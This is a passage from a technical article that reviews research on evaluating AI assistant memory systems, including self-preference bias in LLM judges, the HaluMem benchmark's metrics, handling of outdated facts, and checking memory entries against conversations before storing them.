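S is the average human score for the same answer. The term δ_j captures how high the judge's scores are in general, and β_j how closely they follow the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the extra score a judge gives its own answers. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ_f is the extra score for answers by other models in its family. The constant α is shared by all scores, and η_d adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness.

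Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score both answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. If people scored the judge's own answer at only 0.2, the judge would give it 0.41, and comparing the judge's scores alone would show almost no favouritism.

The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, and three people scored each answer on six qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards theirs. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but large enough to change the ranking of the best models.

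The results differed for faithfulness to the input, the quality closest to support. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers well below what the human scores implied, and Mistral Large favored its own answers more than it did on other qualities. These estimates are less certain because the annotators' chance-corrected agreement on faithfulness was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Human scores this noisy can fail to reflect real differences in quality, which the equation may then count as bias.

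### Comparing judges on the same answer

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference without human scores, by comparing a judge's votes for its own family's answers with other judges' votes for the same answers. Models from four open families chose the better of two answers, and all four favoured their own family's, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other three judges gave them 42.1% of the available votes. Yi's own judge gave them 49.7%, so it favoured them even though it chose them slightly less often than other families' answers.

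Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because of its familiarity. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to tokens of other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family bias by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias.

Recent models show the same preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

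Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than other judges did, yet gave them lower scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that, in the raw results, some of ten judges favoured their own answers and others did the opposite, but it reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a particular model favours itself.

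### When one model writes and checks the entries

Rankings differ from a memory check, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on one entry. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied yes-or-no verdicts that a program can confirm, such as whether a text contains no commas. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that failed a requirement. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

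On these instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Qwen 3 235B had the higher ratio of those two, at 1.30. If the same ratio held for memory entries, a checker that accepts 10% of other models' unsupported entries would accept 13% of its own.

On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, and its own failures may have been harder to spot. But the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of tests with similar difficulty.

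A memory system has a further reason to use different models to write and check entries, even if the model that writes them doesn't favour its own text. A model that misreads a message when writing an entry may well misread it the same way when checking the entry. For example, it could take Dana's "I'm off dairy at the moment" to mean a lasting diet both times. This is an inference, since none of these studies had a model check its own memory entries.

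### Do panels of judges help?

Hiding the author's name, the simplest remedy, doesn't reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was slightly weaker when the judges could see the names (1.15 places) than when they couldn't (1.24 places). Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

On the instruction tests, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from five families was at least as accurate as each judge and reduced self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. A panel also needs balance. When one judge on Awuni and colleagues' panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

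Less bias doesn't always bring much more accuracy, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on entailment. The correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

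independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Without human labels, a developer can't tell which single judge is best, so a panel is still useful protection against choosing a poor one. But using judges from different companies doesn't make their votes independent. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined two model families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

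All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since people disagreed about many of them. Even so, human reviewers of a memory store should see a random sample of the entries that every judge accepted, as well as the disputed ones.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, made judges less sensitive to misleading labels by having them write down and fix their cited evidence before scoring. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores when human scores are available. That corrects a comparison between two memory systems, but it can't show which entries the checker wrongly accepted. For single entries, a developer could use a checker from a different model family than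 the writer and require it to quote the message that supports each entry. The checker could still misread Dana's words, but this requirement would expose the entry about Toulouse, because she never mentioned the city.

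## HaluMem: scoring the contents of a memory store

A memory store may lack facts that the user gave, or keep an old fact next to the one that replaced it. Checking each entry misses both faults, even if every judgment is correct. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests for both by comparing what a system stores with a list of what it should have stored. Most earlier memory tests only ask questions at the end and grade the answers, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the system failed to store the fact, update it or use it.

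### Twenty simulated users

The benchmark follows 20 invented users over 10 to 20 years of promotions, illnesses and changing tastes. For each session, a language model first lists the facts that a system should store, called *memory points*, and then writes a conversation that contains them. The dataset has 3,467 questions and 14,948 memory points. Each point has an importance weight, and 3,122 are marked as updates to earlier facts.

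The dataset also has 2,648 planted false memories, which the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says that a user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user thanks the assistant and talks about Linda and Joseph. A system that stores Mark as the friend has relied on the assistant's words instead of the user's.

The shorter version, HaluMem-Medium, has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. HaluMem-Long has the same memory points but adds unrelated exchanges about topics such as Thomas Edison and the pH of bleach, for a total of about a million tokens per user. After each session that contains memory points, the test collects the entries the system has just written, and GPT-4o scores them.

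### The formulas on a small store

GPT-4o gives each memory point a score s of 1 if the stored entries cover it fully, 0.5 if they cover it partly and 0 if they miss it or get it wrong. It also scores each stored entry, with 1 for fully supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported. The main measures are:

- recall = fully covered memory points / all memory points
- weighted recall = Σ(w · s) / Σw, where w is the importance of each memory point
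- accuracy = Σs / number of stored entries
- target precision = Σs / number of target entries, summed over the target entries only
- false memory resistance = planted memories ignored / all planted memories

A *target entry* is one whose subject matter appears in the list of memory points. Suppose Dana's latest session has four memory points:

| Memory point | Importance | What the system stored | Score |
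|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is allergic to penicillin | 1.0 | The same fact | 1 |
| Dana is a nurse on Ward 6 | 0.8 | Dana is a nurse | 0.5 |
| Dana might move to Lyon in May if a job comes through | 0.8 | Dana is moving to Lyon in May | 0.5 |
| Dana prefers morning appointments | 0.4 | Nothing | 0 |

Only the allergy is fully covered, so recall is 1/4, or 25%. Weighted recall is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3.0, or 60%. The system has stored five entries in total:

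| Stored entry | Score | Target entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is allergic to penicillin | 1 | Yes |
| Dana is a nurse | 1 | Yes |
| Dana is moving to Lyon in May | 0.5 | Yes |
| Dana's sister is a lawyer | 0 | No |
| Dana has a dog | 0 | No |

Accuracy is 2.5/5, or 50%, while target precision is 2.5/3, or 83%. The dog was one of two planted memories. The system ignored the other, that Dana speaks Dutch, so its false memory resistance is 50%.

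### What the systems stored

Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems. The table shows four of them on the shorter version.

| System | Stored entries | Recall | Weighted recall | Accuracy | Target precision | False memory resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16,291 | 42.9% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Supermemory | 22,551 | 41.5% | 64.8% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| MemOS | 71,793 | 74.1% | 84.8% | 59.6% | 86.3% | 44.9% |
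| Memobase | 17,081 | 14.6% | 25.9% | 32.3% | 92.2% | 80.8% |

MemOS has by far the highest recall, partly because it wrote almost five entries for every memory point, and extra entries don't lower recall. But it also stored more than half of the planted false memories. Memobase left out most of the false memories, but it also missed most of the real facts. An empty store would get a perfect score for resisting false memories, so that score means little without recall.

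On the longer version, Mem0 wrote only 2,433 entries. Its recall fell to 3.2% and its resistance rose to 87.7%. MemOS wrote 99,462 entries, and its recall rose to 81.9% while its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

Chen and colleagues take the higher weighted recall as a sign that systems store important facts first. The half credit for partial coverage could also explain the difference. In Dana's example, weighted recall would still be 50%, twice the plain recall, if all four memory points were equally important.

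Seven of HaluMem's nine authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS. This overlap makes an independent check of the scoring more important, though it doesn't show that the test favors MemOS.

### Why accuracy is so far below target precision

The judge's instructions explain most of the gap. Accuracy covers every stored entry, while target precision covers only entries in which every piece of information belongs to a field on the list of memory points, such as job, home or food preference. An entry counts even if the values are wrong. The false entry "Dana is allergic to aspirin" would count and lower target precision, because her allergy is on the list. "Dana's sister is a lawyer" would not count, because the list doesn't mention her sister. A system can therefore invent any number of facts about subjects that aren't on the list without affecting its target precision.

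The target group also excludes entries that mix correct and invented facts. If the system had stored "Dana is a nurse and has two cats", the whole entry would be excluded because the cats are invented. The benchmark's overall F1 score combines recall with target precision, so these inventions don't lower it either. If F1 used accuracy instead of target precision, MemOS's score would fall from 79.7% to about 66%.

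The published counts also show that entries outside the target group scored about 14% on average, for both Mem0 (5,735 entries) and MemOS (26,603 entries).

Chen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to hallucination, but it may be partly due to errors by the judge. The judge's instructions allow support from either the conversation or the list of memory points, so an accurate detail that isn't on the list should score 1. A judge that relies too much on the list might mark that detail as unsupported.

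The longer version gives some reason to suspect this. Its unrelated exchanges contain many harmless facts to store, such as that the user asked about Edison. Supermemory wrote more than three times as many entries on the longer version, but the average score of entries outside the target group fell from about 11% to 4%. Either Supermemory turned these exchanges into false statements about the user, or GPT-4o rejected entries that the conversation supported. People would have to read a sample of the entries to find out which.

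The assistant's words are part of the conversation, and the instructions for scoring accuracy don't exclude them as evidence. The judge could therefore give a planted memory such as "Dana has a dog" full marks for accuracy, even though the same entry lowers the system's false memory resistance. A developer should tell the checker whether a fact that only the assistant mentioned counts as supported.

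### Did anyone check the judge?

Eight human annotators checked 700 sessions, about half of the dataset's shorter version. They judged whether the conversation supported each memory point or answer, and rated 95.7% of the items correct. Their instructions didn't ask them to look for facts missing from the list of memory points, so the rating doesn't show that the list is complete.

Nobody appears to have checked the GPT-4o judge in the same way. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human judgments. On a similar task at TREC, with different texts and instructions, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy against human assessors was only about 74%. HaluMem's large differences in recall probably reflect real differences between the systems, but Mem0 and MemOS differ by only 1.3 points in accuracy, which is too little to rank them.

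If a developer tests the judge by having people label a sample of stored entries, half the sample should come from outside the target group, where the judge's scores are hardest to interpret.

### Testing storage, search and answering separately

*EvalMem* (2026) divides the work differently and does compare its judges with people. For each question that the conversation can answer, it runs three checks:

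1. Does the store contain the fact that the answer needs?
2. Did the system's own search return that fact in a usable form?
3. Can the model answer correctly when it receives the original evidence?

The paper applies these checks to seven memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. The systems answered 68.1% of the questions correctly on average with GPT-4o mini as the model. The checks found a storage fault in 7.7% of all questions, a search fault in 22.1% and an answering fault in 6.5%, and one question can have several faults.

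*EvalMem* and HaluMem count storage faults differently, so these figures don't necessarily contradict HaluMem's finding that most systems failed to store more than half of the memory points. *EvalMem* covers only facts needed to answer a question, and it counts a fault only when the final answer is wrong. HaluMem counts every missing memory point, including details that nobody asks about. MemOS, the only system in both tests, fully covered 74.1% of HaluMem's memory points and showed a storage fault on 8.1% of the LoCoMo questions.

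Finding a fact in a large store is itself difficult, and a poor search will report stored facts as missing. To measure this, the researchers indexed the original LoCoMo conversations, so they knew that the evidence was present. They then searched for the evidence behind 1,540 questions:

| Search method | Evidence missed |
|---|---|
| One search with the question | 29.8% |
| Several kinds of search with the question | 18.4% |
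| One search with the question and the expected fact | 11.3% |
| Several kinds of search with the question and the expected fact | 4.4% |

Adding the expected fact to the search helped most. This is possible in a test, where the expected fact is available, but not for an assistant in use. HaluMem's measure of recall doesn't depend on a search, because it collects all the entries from a session. But its test of updates fetches only the ten most relevant entries for each update, so some updates counted as missing may be in the store.

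The judges in *EvalMem* agree closely with people. On 150 questions, the storage judge, GPT-5 mini, matched the final human label 94.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. The kappa between two people working independently was 0.91. Most disagreements between the judge and the annotators involved condensed summaries that kept the answer but dropped a name or date. The annotators saw only the entries the search found, so these figures measure how well the judge reads those entries and don't account for any the search missed.

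These checks also don't measure the accuracy of a whole store. The storage check tests for invented facts only when the conversation can't answer a question, and then only for facts related to that question. An invented entry about Dana's sister would go unnoticed unless someone asked about her.

### When an old entry conflicts with a new one

Suppose Dana says in January that she lives in Lille, and in June that she has moved to Lyon. The store may keep the old entry, the new one or both. If a claim passes whenever any one entry supports it, the same rule that *MiniCheck* applies to documents, the verdicts are:

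| Entries in the store | "Dana lives in Lyon" | "Dana lives in Lille" | Recall of current address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille only | Unsupported | Supported | 0% |
| Lille and Lyon | Supported | Supported | 100% |
| Lyon only | Supported | Unsupported | 100% |

The second store confirms both addresses, but its recall is the same as the third's. HaluMem's recall instructions have the same effect, since they require the judge to give the best possible score when entries conflict and to mention the conflict in its reasons. The storage check in *EvalMem* also accepts a fact if one entry supports it, even if another contradicts it. This is reasonable for checking whether the current fact is in the store, but it doesn't show whether the outdated fact is still there.

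The accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem either. The entry about Lille was correct in January, when HaluMem would have scored it. The accuracy test in June covers only entries from the June session, so it doesn't recheck the Lille entry.

HaluMem tests updates separately and more strictly. An update counts as correct only if the new fact is complete and the system has replaced the old entry or marked it as outdated. On the shorter version, Mem0 made 25.5% of the updates correctly and MemOS 62.1%. GPT-4o classified nearly all the other updates as omissions.

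Adding the new fact but leaving the old one unchanged doesn't fit the definition of an omission. The instructions assign such cases to a category called "other", but the rates for correct, wrong and omitted updates add up to about 100% for every system, so the results don't show how often a store kept both versions. GPT-4o may have classified these cases as correct, wrong or omitted, or the old entry may not have been among the ten it was given.

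Question-answering results suggest that outdated entries left in memory cause wrong answers. *EvalMem* includes a second dataset in which facts about ten invented users change between sessions. On average, the seven systems answered 63.0% of questions about these facts correctly before the change and 51.5% afterward. EverMemOS had the largest drop, from 63.1% to 45.5%. According to the paper, it adds new records without replacing old ones.

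Deleting the old entry would prevent the conflict, but the assistant could no longer say where Dana used to live. A system can instead keep both entries, with dates, and give the checker all the entries about her address at once. The checker should then accept "Dana lived in Lille in January" and reject "Dana lives in Lille now". A developer can test a store by turning the old value of every changed fact into a present-tense claim and counting each "supported" verdict as an error.

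### Penalizing outdated facts

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, apply a similar test to an assistant's answers. Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated facts that it must leave out. Their score, *forgetting-aware memory accuracy* (FAMA), is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA)), with λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget).

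MPA is the share of the required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of required and outdated facts.

In one example from the paper, a user adds three tasks to a to-do list and later finishes two of them. The answer should contain only the remaining task, preparing lecture materials. If the assistant lists all three tasks, MPA is 1, FAA is 0 and λ is 2/3, so the score is 33%. Scoring only whether the required task appears would give 100%.

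The penalty can change which system comes out ahead. For conversations over a month, the paper adds up the scores on three kinds of task, for a maximum of 300:

| Memory system | Required facts only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 82.5 |
| Nemori | 105.4 | 90.0 |

Nemori includes fewer of the required facts but repeats fewer outdated ones, so it moves from third to first of these three. Across the six memory systems in the study, the average penalty grew from about 18 points for a week of conversations to 29.5 for three months. The researchers read 25 wrong recommendations and traced 16 to outdated preferences.

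Three models vote on whether each fact appears in an answer. Their majority verdict matched human verdicts 88.3% of the time on 100 examples. The models had disagreed on half of these, so agreement with humans is probably higher on ordinary cases, where the models are usually unanimous.

The formula treats an outdated fact as a smaller error than a missing one. Repeating one outdated fact costs 1/(N_presence + N_forget), while leaving out one required fact costs 1/N_presence. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to fill in a form with her address, job and allergy, and the store contains both addresses. If the job and allergy are right, the possible scores are:

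| Address in the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Lyon | 100% |
| Lyon and Lille | 75% |
| None | 67% |
| Lille | 42% |

An assistant that picks one address at random will average 71%, so it can score higher by giving both. Giving both may be acceptable in a conversation, where Dana can correct the assistant, but not on a form that the assistant submits for her. A developer could use a larger λ for facts such as addresses and medicines.

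Uddin and colleagues score answers, so a bad score may come from the store, the search or the model that writes the answer. A developer could score the store directly by checking both lists against its entries. For Dana's address, a store with both entries would have a recall of 100% but a FAMA of 50%.

### Outdated facts that nothing contradicts

A change can also make other entries outdated without contradicting them. If Dana's store lists her commute as 20 minutes, her move to Lyon makes that entry doubtful even though she never mentions the commute again.

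*MEME* (2026) tests six memory systems on such cases. In some, the user has already said what will follow from a change. Dana might say, "If I move to Lyon, I'll take the metro to work", and later report that she has moved. The systems gave the new value in only 3% of these cases. In others, like the 20-minute commute, the correct answer is that the fact is now uncertain, and the systems got 2% right. They got 17% right when the user explicitly asked them to remove a fact. In all three tasks, a system received credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, so some failures may be due to facts that it never stored or couldn't find. A GPT-4o judge graded the answers and matched one author's labels on 98.6% of 144 samples.

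Most systems had stored both the user's rule and the later change, but their search didn't find the change or the model didn't use it. The largest improvement came from a simple system that kept all its notes in one file, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the notes. When a fact changed, Claude worked out the consequences and wrote them into the file, so a later search could find them directly. This closed only part of the gap and cost about 23 times as much as the baseline.

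## Checking a memory entry against the conversation before storing it

The best time to catch a bad entry is just before the system stores it, when the conversation is still available and no answer has relied on the entry yet. The check treats the entry as the claim and the conversation as the reference, and the system can hold back an entry that fails. Scoring a finished store, as HaluMem does, only counts the errors already in it.

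### How much of the conversation to check

The check that needs the least compute reads only the messages that the extraction model cites as its source, but these citations are often incomplete. If "Dana works in Lille" draws on two messages and the system cites only one, the checker will probably reject the entry even though the two messages together support it.

Liu and Zhao checked 400 unedited entries, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem's shorter version. The cited messages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. The researchers then added up to 12 earlier passages found with BM25, a search method based on matching words. With these passages included, about 60% of the entries with insufficient citations had support.

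To label the entries, they first listed everything that each one needs evidence for. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job being the reason. Two separate instances of a language model then answered three questions about each item:

1. Is it clear enough to be true or false?
2. Do any of the passages entail it?
3. Do any of them entail its opposite?

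A fixed rule turned the answers into a label. When the two instances disagreed, a third decided without being told which had given which answer. An entry counted as supported only if every item on its list was supported. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample.

Nine entries remained unresolved. Of the other 391, the history supports 313 and either contradicts or doesn't support 78.

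### Most unsupported entries get through

Liu and Zhao tested three open models as checkers: Qwen 3 30B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judged the 391 entries in three settings. In the first, the model read only the cited messages and judged the entry as a whole. In the second, it made the same judgment with the wider history. In the third, the prompt also listed each thing the entry needs evidence for, but the model still gave one verdict.

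The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It gives the share of the resulting store that would be unsupported.

| Checker | Setting | Valid entries with incomplete citations: kept | All valid entries: kept | Unsupported entries: admitted | Unsupported share of store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Store everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Qwen | Cited messages | 82.1% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
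| Qwen | Wider history | 93.8% | 90.1% | 80.8% | 18.3% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list | 92.9% | 90.7% | 76.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma | Cited messages | 58.0% | 83.7% | 66.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 95.5% | 97.1% | 76.9% | 16.5% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list | 92.0% | 93.9% | 59.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama | Cited messages | 85.7% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama | Wider history | 98.2% | 97.4% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
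| Llama | Wider history and list | 97.3% | 97.4% | 88.5% | 18.4% |

The wider history clearly helps valid entries with incomplete citations, but Qwen kept almost the same number of valid entries overall. The percentages imply that it kept 13 more of the 112 entries with incomplete citations and 14 fewer of the 201 with sufficient citations. Qwen's cutoff was tuned separately for each setting, which may explain part of the loss.

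None of the checkers was good at keeping unsupported entries out. Qwen, given the wider history, would store 282 valid entries and 63 unsupported ones, making 18.3% of the store unsupported, compared with 19.9% if the system stored everything. Gemma with the list did best, at 13.5%, but it would also reject 19 valid entries. Balanced accuracy across the nine combinations ranged from 53% to 67%, and random guessing would score 50%.

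These figures are rough because they rest on only 78 unsupported entries. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's 80.8% runs from about 71% to 88%. Between Qwen's first and third settings, 18 of the 78 verdicts changed, 12 for the better and 6 for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 24% of the time, so the list may not have helped Qwen.

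Wrong labels can't explain the result. If 4% of the labels were wrong in each direction, about 13 of the 78 entries would really be valid. Even if Qwen had admitted all 13, it would still have admitted 50 of the 65 invalid entries.

The choice of models matters more. None of the three is a frontier model, and GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14.1% of the unsupported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's test. That test paired claims with documents instead of conversations, so a developer would have to test whether Astra accepts similarly few unsupported memory entries.

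### Why more evidence can make a false entry look true

Gemma and Llama accepted more unsupported entries when given the wider history than when given only the cited messages. One entry in the data shows how this can happen. It says that Tim has been learning the violin for about four months, but in the conversation he is learning the violin and has been playing the *piano* again for about four months. A checker that finds both the violin and the four months in the history may miss that the four months refer to the piano.

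Liu and Zhao tested this explanation with constructed entries that combine facts from different parts of a conversation in a way the conversation doesn't support. Qwen accepted 88% of them when it judged each entry as a whole. When they replaced the related passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, Qwen accepted 10%, so text length wasn't the main problem.

Splitting entries into atomic facts can hide this kind of error, as it did with the two Marcs. In another constructed test, Qwen caught 60.8% of the unsupported connections when it judged whole entries and 16.5% when it judged atomic facts. Gemma's rate fell from 93.7% to zero, and Llama's from 59.5% to zero.

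A longer list of checks can make the checker reject valid entries. The researchers took valid entries and asked the checker to confirm four additional facts, all of them true. Qwen still admitted 98.1% of the entries, but Llama's rate fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. A developer who adds items to a checklist should retest it on valid entries.

### What a rewrite leaves out

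Many bad entries only repeat what the user said, without the words that qualified it. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes free software that looks for these omissions using word lists and no language model. Five of its seven checks cover the wording around a fact. For each of the five, the table gives an invented example and the check's results on sentences that other researchers had annotated for other purposes. Precision is the share of detected cues that are real, and recall is the share of real cues detected.

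| What the entry loses | Dana's words | Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | "I'm not allergic to aspirin" | Dana is allergic to aspirin | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| A condition | "I'll sell the car if I move" | Dana will sell her car | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A hedge | "I think my shift starts at nine" | Dana's shift starts at nine | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| The speaker | "Marc says Ward 6 is closing" | Ward 6 is closing | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
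| A date | "In March I was on nights" | Dana works nights | untested | untested | untested |

The other two checks concern arithmetic. One flags a conclusion stored without the numbers it is based on, and the other flags a total that no longer matches its parts.

Kwon explains the differences by noting that English has few ways to say "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete, but it has too many ways to express doubt or name a source for a list to cover. The results for denials fit this explanation well. Conditions fit it less well, because Kwon predicted that a list could cover them too, but their F1 is lower than that of hedges. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes mostly from denials.

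Adding words to a list can raise recall on the examples they were chosen to catch without helping much on new ones. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added 40 terms to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. On a second set, written afterward, recall was 14%. Three more rounds of additions brought it to 29%.

These losses matter because an agent may act on how certain an entry sounds. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested agents on constructed cases involving hearsay about access permissions. The agents discounted a memory that was hedged but acted on one stated as fact, regardless of its source. Adding an "unverified" tag to the unhedged version made no difference. A memory system should therefore keep the hedge in the sentence itself.

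### Running the checks on Dana's entry

The software first looks for the sentence in the conversation that shares the most content words with the entry. At least a quarter of the entry's content words must match. "Dana is moving to Lyon in May" passes this step, because "Lyon" and "May" both appear in Dana's message, "I might move to Lyon in May if the job comes through". Applied by hand, the five checks then give these results:

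| Check | In Dana's message | In the entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | None | None | No flag |
| Condition | "if the job comes through" | Missing | Flag |
| Hedge | "might" | Missing | Flag |
| Speaker | Dana speaks for herself | Not needed | No flag |
| Date | "in May" | "in May" | No flag |

The recommended action would be to rewrite the entry, because the missing words are still in the source. The software matches strings of letters, so a version that ignores capitals could count the month "May" as the hedge "may" and fail to detect that the hedge is missing. It would still flag the entry for the missing condition.

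If no sentence in the source matches well enough, the verdict is "uncheckable". "Dana is relocating to France" shares no content words with her message, so the software can't determine whether anything is missing. Kwon advises storing such entries but logging them as unverified. "Dana's relocation depends on her being hired" gets the same verdict, although her message supports it. A developer should count these entries separately, since a system that reworded everything could otherwise appear to make no errors.

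### Comparing the rules with LLM judges

Kwon also compared the rules with two LLM judges on 44 entries from real memory software. A human labeler had marked 20 of them as likely to mislead a later reader. The rules caught 19 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 7 others. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and wrongly flagged none, while Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10 and wrongly flagged one. In explaining the entries they missed, the judges often wrote that the main fact was still there, overlooking that its qualification had been lost.

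The comparison gives the rules an advantage, because Kwon set their matching threshold on the same collection. On 46 entries with deliberately unusual phrasing, the rules caught 15 of the 26 bad ones and Haiku caught 24. Both judges also got the same broad question, whether the entry would mislead someone. Asking explicitly about hedges and conditions might work better.

How useful the rules are depends on what people talk about. Of the 20 bad entries from conversations built around hearsay, 11 had lost a qualification of this kind, compared with only 2 of the 29 from business emails. Kwon alone labeled the emails and gave 70% of the entries the same label on a second pass, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two settings is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

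### Inferences stored as facts

The other 27 bad entries from the emails were wrong, invented or inferred. One recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, but the sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. No hedge or condition was missing, so the rules had nothing to flag.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unsupported entry. A *hallucinated memory write* has no basis in the conversation. A *spurious inference stored* is based on something the user said but claims more than the statement supports. In the paper's example, the user says, "I've been stressed at work lately", and the system stores "User has anxiety disorder". If any statement in the conversation could have prompted the entry, however distantly, it counts as a spurious inference.

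The entry that places Dana's brother-in-law in Toulouse is also a stored inference. Such entries are hard to catch because the conversation contains related evidence.

Ha and colleagues examined wrong answers on LoCoMo and, for unanswerable questions, traced 97.7% of them to the writing of the memory. That share is probably too high, because they first checked whether any stored entry, even a loosely related one, could have led to the answer, and considered the search only if none could. Everything the search returns comes from the store, so very few errors can reach the second step. People agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but this agreement doesn't test the order of the steps.

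Kwon's software has an optional check for added content, in which a language model must quote the closest passage in the source before it gives a verdict. The check caught 8 of the 27 wrong, invented or inferred entries and wrongly flagged 6 others. In a separate run on entries written by Mem0, it flagged 8 of 13. Five of the 8 flagged entries had only replaced a word such as "yesterday" with a calendar date, which a memory system ought to do.

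### Rejecting or repairing an entry

Rejecting a doubtful entry can also cause failures. Liu and Zhao chose questions that depended on a single memory entry and gave a model the correct entry, a distorted one or none. The failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted entry than with the correct one, and 93 to nearly 100 points higher with no entry. The effects will be smaller in ordinary use, where questions don't always depend on a single entry. Still, rejecting "Dana is moving to Lyon in May" would also lose the fact that she may move.

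*ConsistencyGate* (2026) can only accept or reject a fact. It asks a model several times whether the source supports the fact and stores it if the average score is high enough. Repetition helps if the model is uncertain, but Liu and Zhao found that Qwen rarely was. Qwen put the probability of "yes" between 27% and 73% for only 2 of 400 entries, so asking such a model again would mostly return the same mistakes.

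Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe a cascade that tries to repair entries:

1. The system finds the message most similar to the entry, and a small entailment model compares the two. If the message entails the entry, the system stores it.
2. If not, an LLM splits the entry into atomic facts, and the entailment model checks each one against the same message.
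3. The facts that fail go to an LLM, which sees the message and either revises the fact or discards it.
4. The system puts the surviving facts back together.

For Dana's entry, the entailment model should reject "is moving" because "might move" doesn't entail it. The LLM could then restore the missing words. But if the entailment model wrongly accepts the entry, no later step checks it again. This is a real risk here because checkers tend to accept claims that reuse the source's words.

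The cascade also checks each entry against only one message. "Dana works in Lille" needs two messages to support it, so the LLM may discard it as unsupported. In Liu and Zhao's data, 39 of the 201 entries that the cited messages supported needed several passages together.

In *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code makes the final decision on whether to change the memory. An LLM proposes the change and must quote the part of the message that contains the new value. If the change replaces an older value, the LLM must also identify that value. The code then checks that the wording of the proposal overlaps enough with the message and that the older value exists. For example, when a colleague writes "4 pm instead", the system can replace a meeting time of 3 pm, and it keeps the old message in the history.

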